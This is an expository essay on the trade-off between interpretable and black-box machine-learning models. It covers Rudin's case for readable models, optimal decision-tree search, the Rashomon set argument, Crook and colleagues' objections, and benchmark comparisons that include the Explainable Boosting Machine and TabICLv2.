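Cynthia Rudin, who worked on both the Duke entry and CORELS, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that explaining black boxes perpetuates bad practice. She proposed that anyone who wants to use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives should first show that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

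This proposal makes sense only if accurate interpretable models usually exist, which Breiman had denied. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replied that Breiman had compared black boxes with the wrong simple models, including linear models. In a linear model of reoffending, each additional year of age changes the score by the same amount, but the real risk falls with age and then levels off. An additive model can fit that curve and still be readable.

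The other was the CART tree, which Breiman gave a B for prediction. That grade applies only to the trees that CART's greedy search finds, and a more accurate tree of the same size may exist.

Newer optimal-tree programs look for that tree directly. They use CART's pruning score, which is the error rate plus a penalty for each leaf, and search for the lowest score among all possible trees. They rule out large groups of trees at once, so they don't have to check most trees individually. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per leaf and the best tree so far scores 0.20. A tree with 20 leaves would score at least 0.20 even if it made no errors, so the program can skip every tree of that size or larger. If two people have identical inputs but different outcomes, every tree must misclassify one of them, so the program can count that error in advance.

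CART can fail on the problem where the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is yes. An optimal search compares whole trees, so it selects the tree with four leaves and no errors, whose score of 0.04 is better than the 0.51 for a single leaf.

Rudin reports that such programs now take seconds or minutes even on large data sets. But the best tree is still best only on the training cases, and only for the yes/no questions somebody has prepared from the numerical inputs.

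On 79 real yes/no problems, Billa et al. found little difference in accuracy between optimal trees and ordinary greedy trees, although Rudin sees a large difference between CART trees and optimised ones. The greedy trees were slightly more accurate. The optimal trees were much smaller but took about 100 times as long to train. On this evidence, greedy trees are larger than they need to be, but a better search for a single tree would not have closed much of the accuracy gap that Breiman found between trees and forests.

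### Noise and the Rashomon set

Rudin's larger argument is about noise, which means that people with identical records can have different outcomes. No model can then be very accurate, and Rudin expects many different models to do about equally well, probably including some simple ones. Breiman had used this Rashomon effect to argue against interpreting any one model, while Rudin uses it to argue that accuracy doesn't require complexity.

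The formal version relies on the Rashomon set. For a class of models *F* and an error measure *L*, it is

*R*(*ε*) = {*f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*\* + *ε*},

where *L*\* is the lowest error that any model in *F* achieves, and *ε* is the extra error that the analyst will accept. If the best tree with up to ten leaves has an error of 26% and *ε* is one percentage point, the set contains every such tree with an error of up to 27%. For small trees, programs can now list the whole set, so a doctor could choose the tree whose questions make the most medical sense.

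Rudin first argues that noise makes complex models generalise worse. Analysts therefore turn to a simpler class of models, in which a larger share are about equally good.

The second step is to treat each model as a point and measure the distance between two models by how much their predictions differ. Suppose the Rashomon set of a complex class contains a ball of radius *δ*, and every complex model has a simple model within a distance of *δ*. Then the ball contains a simple model close to its centre model. That simple model is also in the Rashomon set, so its error is at most *ε* above the lowest. If the set contains several separate balls of this radius, it contains several simple models.

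The geometric argument is sound, but it depends on how *δ* compares with the size of the set. Having many accurate models doesn't guarantee that any of them is readable. For example, training a random forest 1,000 times with different random seeds produces 1,000 forests of about equal accuracy, none of which a person can read.

The "exactly one" problem can test both assumptions. In this test, a share *q* of the answers is flipped at random, and each model is scored by the average squared error of its predicted probabilities. The best additive model predicts 0.5 for every case, because neither input helps alone. Its error exceeds the lowest possible by (0.5 − *q*)².

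| Share of answers flipped | Extra squared error of the additive model | Accuracy lead of a four-leaf tree over a linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 25 points |
| 20% | 0.09 | 15 points |
| 40% | 0.01 | 5 points |

With *ε* at 0.01, the additive model is in the Rashomon set only when 40% of the answers are wrong and there is little left to predict. The four-leaf tree is in the set at every noise level. Noise does reduce the accuracy lost by using a simpler model, as Rudin says, but for this pair of models it removes the loss only in an extreme case. Choosing a simple form that suits the pattern matters more here than the amount of noise.

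Rudin's account fits Breiman's table, where forests gained most on problems that allow near-perfect prediction and almost nothing on diabetes. It also fits Hoadley's experience at Fair, Isaac, where every model with 27 to 36 inputs performed equally well on the test cases. Rudin considers this the norm.

### Crook and colleagues on effort and difficulty

Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, objected that Rudin had not shown either assumption to hold in general. A Rashomon set may be small, and a large one may contain no simple model. A model from a readable class can also become unreadable if it has to be very large to be accurate.

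Crook and colleagues think some subjects contain patterns too complex for a readable model. Researchers spent decades designing inputs by hand for image recognition and language, but networks that learned their own inputs eventually did better. People recognise a chair easily but can't write down how they do it in terms of pixels. Rudin's 2025 paper largely accepts this. It treats images and language as problems with little noise, where complex networks have proved better, and limits its claim about readable models to problems with noisy outcomes.

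Proving that an accurate simple model exists doesn't show how to find it, and finding the best tree can take impractically long. Crook and colleagues therefore propose a three-way trade-off between performance, explainability and development time. With more time, a team can improve both performance and explainability, but at any deadline it may have to choose between them. They also argue that a team that would spend months designing inputs for a readable model should compare the result with what it could achieve by spending the same months improving and explaining a black box.

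The FICO results show why a comparison should put equal effort into both models. The Duke team designed yes/no inputs that raised XGBoost's accuracy by 2.3 points. If the team had compared its finished model only with XGBoost on the original inputs, the readable model would have appeared 2.9 points more accurate instead of 0.6.

But a readable model can also save effort. From 2007 Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using repair tickets typed by dispatchers and cable records from as early as the 1880s. Boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression. The power company's engineers could discuss the regression, so they helped the team find faults in the data, and the predictions improved.

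### Sixteen readable methods on 216 data sets

In January 2026, Billa et al. published what they believe is the largest comparison of interpretable models so far. They tested nine methods for predicting numbers on 137 data sets and seven methods for predicting yes/no outcomes on another 79.

The methods differed clearly in how well they predicted numbers. The Explainable Boosting Machine, Microsoft's version of the additive model with selected pairs of inputs, came first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, came next, along with an additive neural network and a regression with squares and products of the inputs. Single trees, nearest neighbours and plain linear models did worse. For yes/no outcomes, the Explainable Boosting Machine had a slight advantage and simple Bayes was clearly worst, but the rest were hard to separate. No property of the data sets that the researchers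 measured reliably predicted which method would do best.

The better methods for numbers generally took ten to 100 times as long to train as the simplest ones. Few banks or hospitals would mind if a model took minutes instead of seconds to train, but the time adds up when analysts have to train many versions.

Billa et al. also tested how well the models predict when new cases differ from old ones. They left a quarter of the range of outcomes out of training and tested the models on it. The Explainable Boosting Machine, symbolic regression and the additive network still did best. This counts against Hand's expectation that the simplest models would hold up better, although single trees did lose ground.

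The study included no black-box models, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model instead. It can still help someone who has already decided to use a readable one.

Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert included black boxes in their tests on seven data sets in *XNNTAB* (2025). They used macro F1, which scores how well a model finds each class without false alarms and then averages those scores over the classes. A perfect score is 1.

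| Data set | Better of logistic regression and a single tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.716 |
| Customers leaving a bank | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Income | 0.787 | 0.815 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.957 |
| Car ratings | 0.932 | 0.974 |
| Forest cover | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Hand gestures | 0.448 | 0.638 |

The gap is smallest on the two financial problems and largest on the gestures. XGBoost scored only 0.638 on the gestures, but the readable models scored far lower, so low accuracy alone doesn't show that the outcomes are mostly random and any model would do equally well. The comparison left out additive models, which might have closed part of the gap.

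### The gap to the strongest current models

Since about 2022, black-box models for tabular data have improved again. Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained in advance on a huge number of tables. They use the labelled rows of a new table to predict the labels of the remaining rows, without further training. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compared one of the strongest, TabICLv2, with older methods on four collections of classification problems.

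| Collection | TabICLv2 | CatBoost (boosted trees) | Explainable Boosting Machine | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 (69 data sets) | 87.2% | 84.9% | 84.0% | 76.4% |
| TabArena-Lite (38) | 88.0% | 86.6% | 86.5% | 80.6% |
| TALENT (181) | 83.0% | 79.9% | 77.9% | 73.8% |
| BeyondArena (98) | 83.9% | 82.4% | 82.5% | 78.0% |

Using a readable model lowers predictive accuracy by 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points with the Explainable Boosting Machine and by 6 to 11 points with logistic regression. Between 45% and 80% of the loss with logistic regression therefore came from choosing too simple a model rather than from requiring a readable one. This is good evidence for Rudin's complaint about Breiman's comparisons.

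There is also evidence that a gap in accuracy remains. Compared with boosted trees, the usual black box for tables until recently, the Explainable Boosting Machine was practically level on two collections and behind by 0.9 and 2.0 points on the others. Compared with TabICLv2, a newer black box, it made between 14 and 51 more mistakes per 1,000 cases. The gap is wider for predicting numbers, where its typical error on 119 problems was about a quarter larger than TabICLv2's.

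Eisenberg and colleagues gave every method at most 1,600 training rows, which probably favours a model that has already learned from other tables. A bank with 100,000 past loans might find a smaller gap. The averages also mix problems with very different amounts of noise, so they don't predict the gap for any particular set of patients or borrowers.

Eisenberg and colleagues' own method narrows the gap to between 0.3 and 1.6 points. It starts with a linear rule for the whole table. For each new case, TabICLv2 selects up to 400 similar training rows, and the method fits a linear correction to those rows and adds it to the rule. The combined rule makes the prediction, so a person can see exactly how much each input added to the score. However, both parts of the rule imitate TabICLv2's predictions, and nobody can follow how TabICLv2 chose the similar rows. A rejected applicant could check how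 the rule produced their score, but not why the next applicant was scored by a different rule.
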